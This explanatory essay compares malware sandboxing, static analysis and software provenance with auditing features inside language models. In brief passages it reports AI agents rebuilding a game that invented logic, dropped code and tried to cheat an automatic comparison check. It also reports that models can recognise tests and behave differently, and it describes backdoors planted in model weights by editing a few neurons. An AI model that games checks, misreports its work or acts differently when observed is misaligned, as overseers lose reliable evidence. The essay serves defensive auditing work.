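The sandbox starts from a saved copy of a clean machine, with an operating system, ordinary software and perhaps some documents and browsing history to make it look used. It copies in the file being tested and runs it, and a script may move the mouse and click on windows. Meanwhile, monitoring software records system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, start another program or send data. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, by Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, builds on a tool that logs the type of each request and its details,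 such as the file name. After a few minutes, the sandbox stops the program and condenses the log into a report of the files the program changed, the settings it altered and the network addresses it contacted. A set of rules or a trained classifier scores the report and produces a verdict. The sandbox then restores the saved copy so that nothing the program left behind affects the next test.

A clean verdict therefore describes one run, on one machine, with one set of inputs, for a fixed time. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used sandboxes and found that fewer than 40% documented these settings. Readers of the other papers can't tell what a negative result covers.

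### Three kinds of machine

The choice of machine determines what the sandbox can record and how easily a program can tell that it is in one.

| | Emulator | Virtual machine | Bare hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the program runs | software imitates the whole computer, including the processor | the program shares a real processor, under software that keeps it isolated | the program has a real computer to itself |
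| What analysts can record | every instruction, if they accept the delay | system calls, memory and network traffic | network traffic, the disk afterwards, and whatever a tool on the machine itself can log |
| Main weakness | slow, and the imitation is imperfect | less detail, and still some signs of an artificial machine | hard to extend and to run on a large scale |

A monitoring tool inside the test machine can record which program made a request, but the program may detect it. Running the tool outside the machine makes it harder to detect, but a recording of network traffic, for example, doesn't show which program sent the data. Alrawi and colleagues found that most researchers accept imperfect hardware in exchange for speed and flexibility, and that few use bare-metal machines. They recommend comparing the records of at least two monitoring tools.

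### Why a quiet run may mean little

If a program never runs, it has no behaviour to judge as either clean or malicious. Hexacorn's *Enter Sandbox 30*, a post on a malware analyst's blog, describes a test with Notepad, the Windows text editor. The analyst cut off the end of the file so that it could not run, then submitted it to several online analysis services. Some recognised that the file was corrupted but put it through a full behavioural analysis anyway. The reports also listed abilities such as taking screenshots, because the file mentions a function that Notepad uses for printing. Hexacorn's broader complaint is that these services often call a file clean when it needs more analysis. Checking first whether the Notepad file was complete would have shown that it could not run.

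Other programs start but lack something they need. *Sandbox scores are not an antivirus replacement* (2024), by an analyst at the antivirus company G DATA, lists programs with missing prerequisites among the samples that commonly lead to wrong verdicts. In tests by Alrawi and colleagues, 72% of the samples from one malware family crashed on launch because system components were missing or the samples were incompatible with Windows 10.

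A program may also act only under certain conditions. The Michelangelo virus did nothing on most days and delivered its payload on 6 March. Blackmoon, which attacks online banking, looks for particular programs to inject its code into and quits if none of them is running. Finally, some malware detects that it is being observed and suppresses its malicious behavior, so it may appear clean, as G DATA notes.

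The same list contains harmless programs that look malicious. Backup software changes and renames large numbers of files, much as ransomware does. Games read keystrokes because players steer with the keyboard, and some sandboxes therefore flag them as spyware. For this reason, the G DATA analyst ignores the verdicts and reads the underlying observations, taking "malicious" to mean "found interesting indicators" and "clean" to mean "found nothing interesting". Understood this way, "clean" is the weakest of the three absence-of-harm claims, that a particular test found nothing.

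Alrawi and colleagues also measured how much a sandbox's set-up affects what it records. They ran 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes for up to two minutes each. One sandbox had default settings, and the other had 18 extra applications, 280 invented documents, saved passwords and simulated mouse clicks. The prepared sandbox recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much of the activity that the researchers knew to expect, depending on the type of trace. For a family called AgentTesla, it recorded the expected file activity in 74.5% of samples, while the default sandbox recorded it in one sample out of 200. The two sandboxes were different products, one commercial and one free, so the preparation may not explain the whole difference. But an analyst with only the default sandbox would have seen no sign of the expected file activity in the other 199 samples.

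### What more time adds

For years, analysts chose the length of a run largely by feel. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues sent a harmless probe to commercial services and found that 32 sandboxes typically ran it for 30 seconds to four minutes. To find out what such short runs miss, they ran about 100,000 Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. The team ran the malicious programs, about 86,000 of the total, soon after they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products.

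The researchers measured behaviour in basic blocks, which are stretches of code without a branch, and used an emulator to record each block the first time it ran. Counting system calls would have been misleading, because ransomware that encrypts ten thousand files makes many calls from the same few lines of code.

Küchler and colleagues observed programs for up to 15 minutes. Of all the code that ran in that time, 98% had appeared within the first two minutes. Many programs had finished by then, but the result was similar for those that ran the full 15 minutes, which showed over 90% of their eventual code in the first minute. The last five minutes added 0.2%. The researchers also trained a classifier on the records of programs that ran for at least five minutes. The probability that it would rank a random malicious program above a random harmless one was 0.968 with one minute of data, 0.965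 with five and 0.966 with ten.

A single run exposed only 10 to 40% of the code in a typical program, about 22% on average, so the 98% is not the share of a program that a two-minute run reveals. Programs that ran for the full 15 minutes reached 26%, compared with 19% for those that stopped within the first minute. Evidently, most of the remaining code needed different conditions rather than more time, or would never have run at all.

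Whether the two-minute rule holds also depends on the harm in question. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study that ran malware for an hour and found that the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the programs contacted. An analyst who wants to block those addresses would have to wait much longer than one who wants to classify the file.

Before calculating any of this, Küchler and colleagues discarded about a tenth of the programs for showing too little activity. They required at least 50 meaningful system calls and 4,000 basic blocks. The discarded programs included 8,402 malicious ones, which a sandbox that treats inactive programs as harmless would have passed. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the remaining programs had detected the sandbox and kept running without doing harm.

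### From the sandbox to real machines

Antivirus products often have to judge a program while it runs on a customer's computer, because sending it to a sandbox first would take too long. Researchers usually train and test detectors for this job on sandbox records. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked whether the results also apply outside the sandbox.

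In the first half of 2018, an antivirus company recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 programs on customers' machines in more than 100 countries. About 900 of the programs turned out to be malware. The company's other defences had failed to classify any of them, so observing them as they ran was the last chance to catch them. For comparison, Kaya and colleagues collected records of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They set every detector to a specificity of 99%.

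| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| sandbox records | sandbox records | about 95% |
| sandbox records | real machines | about 17% |
| real machines | real machines | about 49% |

Part of the drop occurs because the programs are harder to detect, since easy cases never reach this stage. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to contain the same mix of malware families as the real machines, one detector's sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Its sensitivity on real machines was 16.7%, and most of this further drop presumably comes from the change of environment.

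The detectors had partly learned to recognise the sandbox. In one of the two sets of sandbox records, 9% contained a file from a particular web browser, and all of those came from malware. On real machines the same file was rare and appeared only with harmless programs. The detectors had also learned to associate very short records with malware, probably because evasive malware tends to quit early in a sandbox. On real machines, short records were no more likely than long ones to come from malware.

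Harmless programs changed their behaviour too. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads game files or starts the game, depending on what the user clicks. One sandbox recorded a download and the other recorded almost nothing, probably because it had no internet connection. Neither recorded the game starting, so a detector trained on their records had no example of the program's main function.

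The 17% describes a rule learned in one place and applied in another, so it is not the share of malware that a sandbox catches. The analyst runs and judges the attachment in the same sandbox, so 63.2% is the closer figure. If one such file in ten is malicious, a clean result lowers the probability that the attachment is malicious to 0.8% at a sensitivity of 93.2%, but only to 4.0% at 63.2%. An analyst who relied on the published 93.2% would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

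The data are old and the malware samples few, and a vendor with more records would probably do better than 49%. Sensitivity was still rising as training data were added, from 35% with a quarter of the data to 41% with half. But Kaya and colleagues chose the best versions of their detectors by looking at the test results, which inflates all the figures. By combining several corrections, they raised the 17% to 22% and the 49% to 52%. They matched the sandbox training data to the malware families seen on real machines, or gave doubtful programs less absolute labels, and then trained the detector to treat different records of the same program alike. This last step, which was meant to address differences in surroundings, added less than two percentage points. Training on records from real use helped far more than any of these corrections.

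### Exploring more than one path

Analysts usually deal with hidden conditions by making the program take branches it would not have taken by itself. Moser and colleagues built an early system that does this. It tracks certain inputs, such as the date, the contents of a file or a message from the network, through the program's memory. When a decision depends on one of these inputs, the system saves a snapshot and lets the program continue. Later it returns to the snapshot, changes the input so that the decision goes the other way, and observes the program again.

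The Blaster worm, for instance, launches an attack only after a certain date in August, so an ordinary sandbox run in January shows no attack. Moser and colleagues' system detects that the program compares the date with another value, changes the date, and records the attack along with the condition that triggers it. The system has to change every copy of the date in memory and every number calculated from it. Otherwise the program would be working with two dates at once and might crash or behave in a way that would be impossible in a real run.

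They tested the system on 308 malware samples from an antivirus company. Of these, 172 made decisions based on inputs that the system tracked. Exploring the extra paths increased the code that ran by more than 10% in 151 of the 172, and more than tripled it in 43. One worm attacked only if its own file had a particular name, and a normal run of it had shown about a thirty-fifth of the code that the system eventually reached.

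Exploring multiple paths is slow because each new decision can double their number. Moser and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. Botacin, in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, compared several newer techniques on 21,000 samples. Forcing the program down every branch found the most paths but was very slow. The published tools that Botacin surveys take from about two minutes to 47 hours per sample. Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni (2025), in *Pfuzzer*, instead vary the environment the program runs in and use code coverage to guide the search. In 36% of samples, their tool found activity that its best competitor had missed. Even so, they say manual analysis is still the main way to find behaviour that appears only on certain machines.

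Analysts who explore more paths can also report how much of the program ran. A clean verdict could then read: "no malicious action in four runs of two minutes on Windows 10 with internet access, during which 31% of the unpacked code ran." A verdict without such a figure should count as incomplete. But even a high percentage doesn't settle the matter, because the harmful part may be a few lines in the code that didn't run. A thorough test may also produce a low percentage, because malware authors pad their programs with code that can never run. Botacin points out that people looking for ordinary bugs can stop at a crash, whereas those looking for malice have no agreed stopping point. When analysts force a program down a path, the harmful action at the end may be something the program could never reach in normal use.

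### What a run means for a feature

A feature can't run by itself, so to observe the one that responds to leases, bread recipes, code comments and football commentary, the auditor runs the whole model on a set of inputs. The auditor records how strongly the feature is active on each token and what the model then writes or does. Since a harmful answer may have nothing to do with the feature, even when the feature is active, the auditor also has to repeat each input with the feature ablated and compare the answers.

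Observing an unnamed feature is in some ways easier than analysing malware. The auditor can log every activation exactly, as an emulator logs every instruction, and can repeat an input as often as needed. A model that keeps nothing between conversations is trivial to reset, but testing a model that works as an agent, with files and accounts, requires a clean machine just as testing malware does.

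The reasons for distrusting a quiet run apply fairly directly to features. A feature that was never active during the test is like the broken Notepad. Paulo and colleagues found that the share of inactive features fell from 15% to 5% when the passages became longer, which suggests that the test conditions are often the cause. A feature may also be active but lack something it needs to have an effect. If it makes the model more willing to delete files, a test without file access will show nothing. Or it may matter only in a kind of conversation that the test omitted, such as a long negotiation in Portuguese. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

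### A coverage figure for features

Code coverage has no established equivalent for features, but an auditor could construct one from two things: how strongly the feature was active and in what kinds of context. The auditor divides the range between zero and the highest activation in a large reference sample into bands, and sorts the inputs into kinds, such as legal documents, recipes and programming. Each combination of a band and a kind of context is a cell. A cell counts as tested if the auditor has compared the model's answers with and without the feature on at least m inputs that fall into it. Two figures then describe the test:

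cell coverage = number of tested cells / number of all cells

use coverage = share of the feature's activations in real use that fall into tested cells

Five bands and 40 kinds of context give 200 cells. Suppose a test with m = 30 fills 70 of them, and these 70 hold 97% of the feature's activations in a sample of real conversations. Use coverage is then 97% and cell coverage is 35%. The gap is similar to the one between 98% and 22% in Küchler and colleagues' study, and quoting only the higher number would be just as misleading. Use coverage is the better guide to everyday harm, but a harmful effect that depends on unusual circumstances would probably be in one of the other 130 cells.

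Some of those 130 cells may be impossible to fill because the feature never becomes that active in that kind of text. These cells are like the padding in a malware file. The auditor often can't prove that a cell is impossible to fill, but can report the cells that a serious search failed to reach separately from those that nobody tried. Steering can test both kinds, because it can set the feature to any strength in any context without an input that would naturally produce it. Like forcing a path in a program, this shows what the model would do in that state, but not whether the state ever occurs.

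The analogy is weakest in the choice of contexts. A program's code is a definite set of instructions, even if padding makes them hard to count, but the auditor has to invent the list of contexts, and a coarser list raises the coverage figure. Merging the 40 kinds into four would probably raise cell coverage to nearly 100% without any extra tests. So a published coverage figure would need to come with the list, preferably one fixed before the test began.

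A more careful list of contexts soon requires far more tests. Distinguishing ten languages, five formats and whether the model has tools turns 40 kinds of context into 4,000, and 200 cells into 20,000. At 30 inputs per cell, that is 600,000 inputs for one feature. Even then, by the rule of three, 30 harmless results only put an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of harm within a cell. One pass through the model records the activations of every feature at once, but the auditor has to ablate each feature separately to compare the model's behavior with and without it. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, these comparisons would take about 39 billion additional runs. Auditors could log every feature, but they would have to choose a small number for full testing.

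### What to copy from the sandbox

Logging carries over to feature audits with little change, and so does recording the settings. If an auditor reports the length of the passages, the languages, the tools available to the model and the number of inputs on which the feature was active, others can see what a negative result covers. Coverage figures also seem worth adopting, although nobody has yet shown that features with high coverage cause fewer surprises later.

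The easiest improvement would be to add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for features that the test did not exercise enough. Küchler and colleagues set a similar threshold for programs, with a minimum of 50 system calls and 4,000 basic blocks. They admit that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but the rule kept idle programs from counting as observed. An auditor could require, for example, 1,000 activations, at least some of them in the highest band, and a use coverage above 90%. A feature that fell short of any of these limits would be inconclusive, however harmless it looked. Every feature in a test would also be inconclusive if the test missed a known harmful one. This follows Alrawi and colleagues' advice to try out a sandbox on malware whose behaviour is already known.

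The two-minute limit has no counterpart for features, because a feature does not unfold over time as a program does. Auditors could still copy the method behind it by counting how many new cells each additional thousand inputs fills. When that number approaches zero, running more text of the same sort adds little. The count does not show whether text of a different sort would fill more cells, a limit that also applied to the programs that had shown nearly all their code after a minute.

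Automatic scoring transfers poorly from malware to features. A sandbox can look for acts that are suspicious in themselves, such as encrypting a user's documents, though it still confuses ransomware with backup software. A feature performs no such acts, so the auditor has to judge the model's answers, and a feature that is active while the model describes a poisoning may be helping it write a crime novel. A classifier trained on test records to identify harmful features would also need a trial on records from real use, because it could pick up on quirks of the test prompts, as the malware detectors did with a web browser.

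In Kaya and colleagues' study, records from real use helped most, raising sensitivity from 17% to 49%. Antivirus companies have these records because their software runs on customers' machines, but academic researchers mostly don't. Like antivirus companies, AI developers have records from real use, in the form of conversations that they may be able to use if their privacy rules allow it. An outside auditor with only public text and invented prompts has something closer to the sandbox records.

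## Reading the code, and trusting where it came from

A sandbox shows only the code that runs, which was about 22% of a typical program in Küchler and colleagues' study. To judge the rest, an analyst has to read it (static analysis) or trust whoever supplied the program.

### From bytes to meaning

A binary is a long row of numbers. In an example from *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026), five of the bytes are b9 01 00 00 00. A disassembler translates them into the instruction "put the number 1 in register ecx" (a register is one of the processor's own storage slots). This step is straightforward. A decompiler then reconstructs source code that could have produced the instructions. This requires guesswork, because compiling a program discards much of its structure and the programmer's names, which is why the output is full of labels like FUN_00130550.

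The analyst next traces control flow, meaning which parts of the program can run after which, and data flow, meaning where each value comes from and goes. Grabowski and colleagues hid a backdoor, a secret way for an outsider to take control, in a web server and asked AI agents to find it. Claude Opus 4.5 first found that part of the server could run system commands, which many harmless programs also do. The control flow showed that the main program used this part. The data flow showed that the commands came from an undocumented field in a visitor's request, so anyone who knew about the field could control the server.

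A scanner can check files without any of this understanding. It searches each new file for a large collection of signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malware.

Packing hides almost everything from a disassembler except the short routine that unpacks the rest. Repacking a program also changes its bytes, so old signatures may no longer match. Other kinds of obfuscation leave the code visible but add branches that never run, or hide which system functions the program calls.

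### What classifiers learn from packed files

Packing has surprisingly little effect on classifiers that only look at files. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected 118,111 Windows programs for *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They trained classifiers on 16,611 harmless programs and 67,000 malicious ones from 670 families, and kept the other malicious programs for later tests. The static classifier used properties of the file, such as short byte sequences, instructions and pieces of text, and the behavioural classifier used records of sandbox runs of up to five minutes. On equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the static classifier was right 95.7% of the time and the behavioural one 92.9%. A classifier that used both kinds of information reached 94.8%.

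At least 22% of the malware in the 670 families was packed or protected with known tools, and the researchers did not unpack it. Yet the static classifier did no worse on families with many packed samples (the correlation was 0.015). It relied less on instructions in packed files than in unpacked ones (8% of importance by the researchers' measure, compared with 23%) and more on short byte sequences (62%, compared with 49%). Many packers leave parts of a file unchanged, and some encrypt so weakly that distinctive sequences are still distinctive after encryption. The classifier can therefore recognise a packed file from the patterns that remain, even though most of the code is unreadable.

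This kind of recognition works best on malware that resembles the training data. The static classifier caught about 97% of malware from families it had seen, but 81.5% from families it had not. The behavioural classifier's detection rate fell less, from 92% to 89.8%. A more varied training set helped a great deal. When trained on 70 families instead of 670, the static classifier caught only 55.6% of malware from unseen families.

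An auditor might likewise train a classifier on the weights or activation patterns of features known to be harmful. Unnamed features are the least likely to resemble those examples, so the classifier's accuracy on known features would be a poor guide to how many harmful unnamed features it misses.

### Why no detector is always right

Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that better tools can reduce such errors but never eliminate them. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) treats viruses as programs that modify other programs to include a copy of themselves, possibly an altered one. He assumes that a perfect virus detector exists and derives a contradiction.

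1. Suppose that a detector D can examine any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Somebody who has D can write a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing more. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
4. In the first case CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong. In the second case CV is a virus, and D was wrong again. So D can't exist.

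Watching the program run doesn't help. Cohen points out that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a binary, fits this definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. It fits the definition only on certain inputs, so a monitor would need to recognise those inputs in advance, which is the original problem again.

Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) brought these ideas to a journal audience. The argument shows only that each detector fails on at least one program, perhaps one that nobody would ever write. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) adds a second theorem, that undetectable viruses exist. These viruses change their own code, and no detector can recognise every version without making mistakes on other programs.

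Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, covers far more than viruses. For any property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack, such as "ever prints a password", no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. This is because, for any program P, we can build a new program that runs P silently, then prints a password if P finishes. Checking whether the new program ever prints a password would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. If we count changes to other programs as output, Cohen's result is a special case of Rice's theorem.

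### What remains possible

These theorems show that no detector can handle every program, always answer and never err, so useful detectors give up at least one of these. Cohen gives the example of a virus that marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line. A scanner can easily refuse to run such files, until the attacker changes the mark. Cohen also suggests reporting actions that are rare in normal use. This method misses some viruses and raises some false alarms, and an attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it.

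A detector could also be allowed to return "unknown". If D returns "unknown" for CV, its output is not false and the contradiction disappears. Such a detector can be right whenever it gives a definite verdict, but it may give one for only a small share of ordinary programs.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, requires the supplier of a program to prove that it is safe. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof against the code. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and always ends. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the check fails if anyone has altered the program so that it breaks the policy. Linux does something similar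 for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside its core. It refuses to load any that it can't show will end and stay within their permitted memory, so it rejects some harmless ones.

A proof of this kind supports the strongest absence-of-harm claim, that no input leads to harm, but only for the harms the policy describes. A program that obeys every rule about memory can still send a customer list to a competitor if it has permission to read files and use the network.

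Nobody has a policy that covers all malicious behaviour. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues reviewed 491 papers for *Challenges and Pitfalls in Malware Research* and note that the field has several definitions of such behaviour. They chose one that depends on whether the program makes a system do what an attacker wants, which can't always be determined from the code. The same remote-control program may be a support tool in one office and spyware in another.

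### AI agents that read binaries

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* announced Project Ire, a prototype AI agent that reverse-engineers a program without any information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. Ordinary tools first identify the file type and reconstruct the control flow. A language model then examines the important functions one by one, using decompilers and other tools, and logs what it finds. Before giving a verdict, it can have another tool check the claims in its report against the log and statements from human experts. In one case, this tool flagged as unsupported the agent's claim that a function was there to obstruct analysis.

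Microsoft tested the agent on publicly available Windows drivers and on nearly 4,000 "hard-target" files, which its other automated tools had failed to classify. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is another word for sensitivity. The last two rows of the table are approximate values derived from Microsoft's figures using Bayes' rule, not results Microsoft reported.

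| | Windows drivers | Hard-target files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Share of files that were malicious | 54% | 55% |
| Chance that a file was malicious after a "benign" verdict | 17% | 49% |

The second result is respectable for blocking malware, since nearly nine in ten alarms were correct. It is almost useless for clearing files, though, because a "benign" verdict lowered the chance of malware only from 55% to 49%. Microsoft emphasises the precision and the low rate of false alarms, but a claim that something is harmless depends mainly on recall, the share of malware that was detected.

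Microsoft planned to use the prototype in its Defender products under the name Binary Analyzer. Models have improved quickly since then. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of them at the first try and 68.7% when it was allowed four tries. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 88.0% and 99.2%.

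These scores show great skill at understanding code, but clearing a file is a different task. Unlike a challenge, a clean file contains nothing to find, so the agent must decide when it has looked hard enough. Grabowski and colleagues included clean files in their benchmark, BinaryAudit, in February 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, and across models, 28% of the runs on clean files ended in a false report. In a later ranking of 26 models, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* puts the same model second at detecting backdoors.

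One failure involved a network program to which the researchers had added seven lines so that it would execute any command that arrived in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was probably a legitimate feature and moved on without tracing where the command came from. As in AuditBench, the agent had the evidence but misjudged it.

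### Why games are easier to rebuild than files are to clear

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. Decomp.dev, a website where volunteers shared tools and tracked progress, announced its closure on 15 October because AI had "broken" the community side of the work.

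An automatic check made this possible, along with better models and years of earlier work by volunteers. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, the agent compiles its reconstruction with the original compiler and settings and compares the result with the game as sold. The reconstruction passes if every byte matches. An agent can repeat this for hours without anyone reading its work.

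Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, reports that a group of agents working without such a check rebuilt about 80% of a first-person shooter in the first month. The game started and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read, but much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and dropped parts they considered unnecessary. A reviewing agent let these errors through, partly because it accepted the explanations the other agents had written in their comments. Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original, which the agents first tried to cheat, according to *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By October, they had reconstructed 99% of the functions, and 83% matched byte for byte.

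Microsoft notes that malware classification has no equivalent check that a computer could run. Even with a perfect reconstruction of the email attachment, the analyst would know what the program does but would still have to judge whether that is harmful. Descriptions of features are also often like the code from Heumann's first month, readable and plausible but wrong in places. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closest to a comparison with the original by rebuilding an activation vector from its description, but the match is only partial.

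### Certifying origin

Most people never examine the programs they use and instead trust the supplier. Dambra and colleagues did the same when they needed harmless files for their study, and nobody read all 16,611 programs to confirm that they were harmless. The researchers installed the packages from Chocolatey, a moderated collection of Windows software, on a clean machine and took the programs they found there. They removed any file that more than three antivirus products flagged, which also excluded difficult cases such as legitimate hacking tools.

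In terms of Bayes' rule, a trustworthy origin lowers the prior probability that a file is harmful, and reading the file then updates that probability. Four practices provide evidence of origin.

- **Signing.** The publisher computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever any byte of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the key's holder signed.
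- **Allowlists.** A computer runs only programs on an approved list.
- **Reputation.** Security software considers how long a file has existed, how many computers have it and who published it.
- **Reproducible builds.** Several parties compile the same source code independently and compare the results, which exposes a binary that does not come from that source.

Signing protects well against substitution if the user's computer checks the signature. Grabowski and colleagues mention state-sponsored attackers who replaced legitimate copies of Notepad++, a text editor, with infected ones. But a signature doesn't show that the signed program is harmless, or that the signer knows what is in it.

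A program's source code may not show everything the program contains. Cohen discusses a compiler, designed by Ken Thompson, that detects when it is compiling a system's login program and adds a secret way in. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and inserts the code that does all this, so the source code of both programs can look clean. Reproducible builds would not reveal the change if everyone used a descendant of the same compiler. Cohen's remedy is to write a new login program and a new compiler that are so different from the old ones that the infected compiler fails to detect them.

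### The xz backdoor

In 2024, an attacker got through nearly all of these defences by becoming a trusted supplier. Xz Utils is a free compression package included in most Linux systems. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to it, and over about two years gained the maintainer's trust and the right to publish new versions. The versions Tan released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some systems, the program that accepts remote logins also loads code from xz, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems.

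Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data for the compressor. A script that extracted it was in the archives that Linux distributions build their packages from, but not in the public repository where other developers read the code. The signature was valid because Tan was entitled to sign, and the package had an excellent reputation. Reproducing the build from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but such comparisons were not routine.

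Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor at the end of March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in ordinary use. Attackers still often use supply chains, and Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes threats as moving increasingly through trusted relationships between organisations, software and suppliers.

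### Reading a network

In some ways a network is easier to read than the email attachment. An auditor with the weights has every number that determines the output, and none of them stay encrypted until the model runs. A forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, has a fixed number of steps, so it always ends. Turing's result concerns programs that may never finish, so the theorems of Cohen and Rice do not apply directly to a single pass. They become relevant when a model works as an agent that can write and run its own programs.

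A computer could therefore answer any precise question about a forward pass by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of simple networks is NP-complete. In practice, this means that every known method can need work that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

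Some static reading of features is cheap. Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, fᵢ its strength, and wₜ the vector that the last layer uses to score token t as the next token. If we ignore a rescaling step before the output, the feature's direct contribution to the score is

fᵢ · (wₜ · dᵢ)

An auditor can calculate wₜ · dᵢ for every feature and token without running the model. The result resembles the list of system functions that a binary uses, which gave Claude its first clue in the web server case. The calculation is exact, but it leaves out most of what matters, because later layers also take the feature as input, and its effect on them depends on what else is active. Even if the feature from the lease and the bread recipe favoured no particular token, it could affect the answer through those layers.

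The auditor also needs to know what to look for. A policy on memory access can be written in a page, but nobody has defined "does not help anyone poison a colleague" precisely enough for a proof in a way that still allows lectures on toxicology. A developer could in principle supply a proof with a network, as with proof-carrying code, but for now it could cover only narrow statements, such as a limit on one feature's direct contribution to one token. Better decompilers would not solve this either, because they restore something like the source code that a programmer wrote, and a trained network never had any.

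### Looking for tampered weights

Static analysis of weights has had more success with a narrower question, whether somebody has altered a model after training. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons. These neurons stay almost inactive until a trigger appears in the text, which is another reason not to call a feature harmless just because it was "dead" in a sample. Without an untouched copy for comparison, defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that leading AI agents can identify such edits.

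Passing this test divides the odds of this kind of tampering by about ten. But if one model in 1,000 has been altered, about 99% of the alarms will be false. The defences also benefit from the recognisable structure that the attack leaves in the weights. A harmful feature that arose in ordinary training may not have that structure, so the 91.4% figure does not measure how often an audit would find such a feature.

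An auditor with a trusted earlier copy of a model can see exactly which weights changed, but still has to find out what the change does. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) stresses that comparing a model with a reference, detecting tampering without one, and investigating a suspicious model answer different questions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads the trigger of a hidden behaviour from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. It also warns against inferring causes from the size of a change, since editing the weights where the trigger's trace appeared did not remove the behaviour.

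Neither result refutes the impossibility theorems for neural networks. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that such theorems assume an adversary who constructs the weights. An auditor who trusts the developer may be able to disregard that case, but the verdict then depends partly on where the model came from.

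### What a feature's history can show

Signing carries over easily to networks if the developer signs the whole model. The developer can sign the file of weights, and an auditor can quote the file's hash in the report. A verdict on feature 10,361 would then refer to one specific model and SAE, and anyone could check whether the model in use is the one the auditor examined. *Lazare, veni foras* similarly recommends treating weights like code, auditing them before release and monitoring later updates.

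An auditor can trace a feature's history, even though it has no publisher who could sign it. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The auditor can run the same texts through each checkpoint and look for where the feature first appears, ideally with a dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together. If the feature from the lease and the bread recipe was already present halfway through training on general web text, a small dataset that a contractor supplied months later can't have introduced it. If it appeared only after training on that dataset, the auditor has a manageable amount of text to read. Three teams in the 2025 auditing game succeeded with the help of a search through training data.

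This evidence is much weaker than a signature. Two files either have the same hash or they don't, but features in two checkpoints are more or less similar, and the auditor has to choose how similar is enough. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also find partly different features, so a feature may seem to appear or vanish because of differences between the SAEs. Outsiders normally can't repeat the training to confirm the developer's account, as they can with a reproducible build, because training costs too much and small differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights.

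A feature's role can also change after it first appears. A model may form a feature for recognising lies while training on novels and court reports, and later training may connect that feature to the model's own answers. The feature would then have a harmful use even though it appeared early and came from harmless data. An auditor would therefore need to track both its direction and its connections across checkpoints.

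If a feature appeared before the model was trained on a contractor's data, the contractor is much less likely to have planted it. That early date hardly matters when the auditor is worried about harm nobody intended, because general web text contains plenty of fraud and violence that a model could learn from.

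## Testing against a fixed list of known hazards

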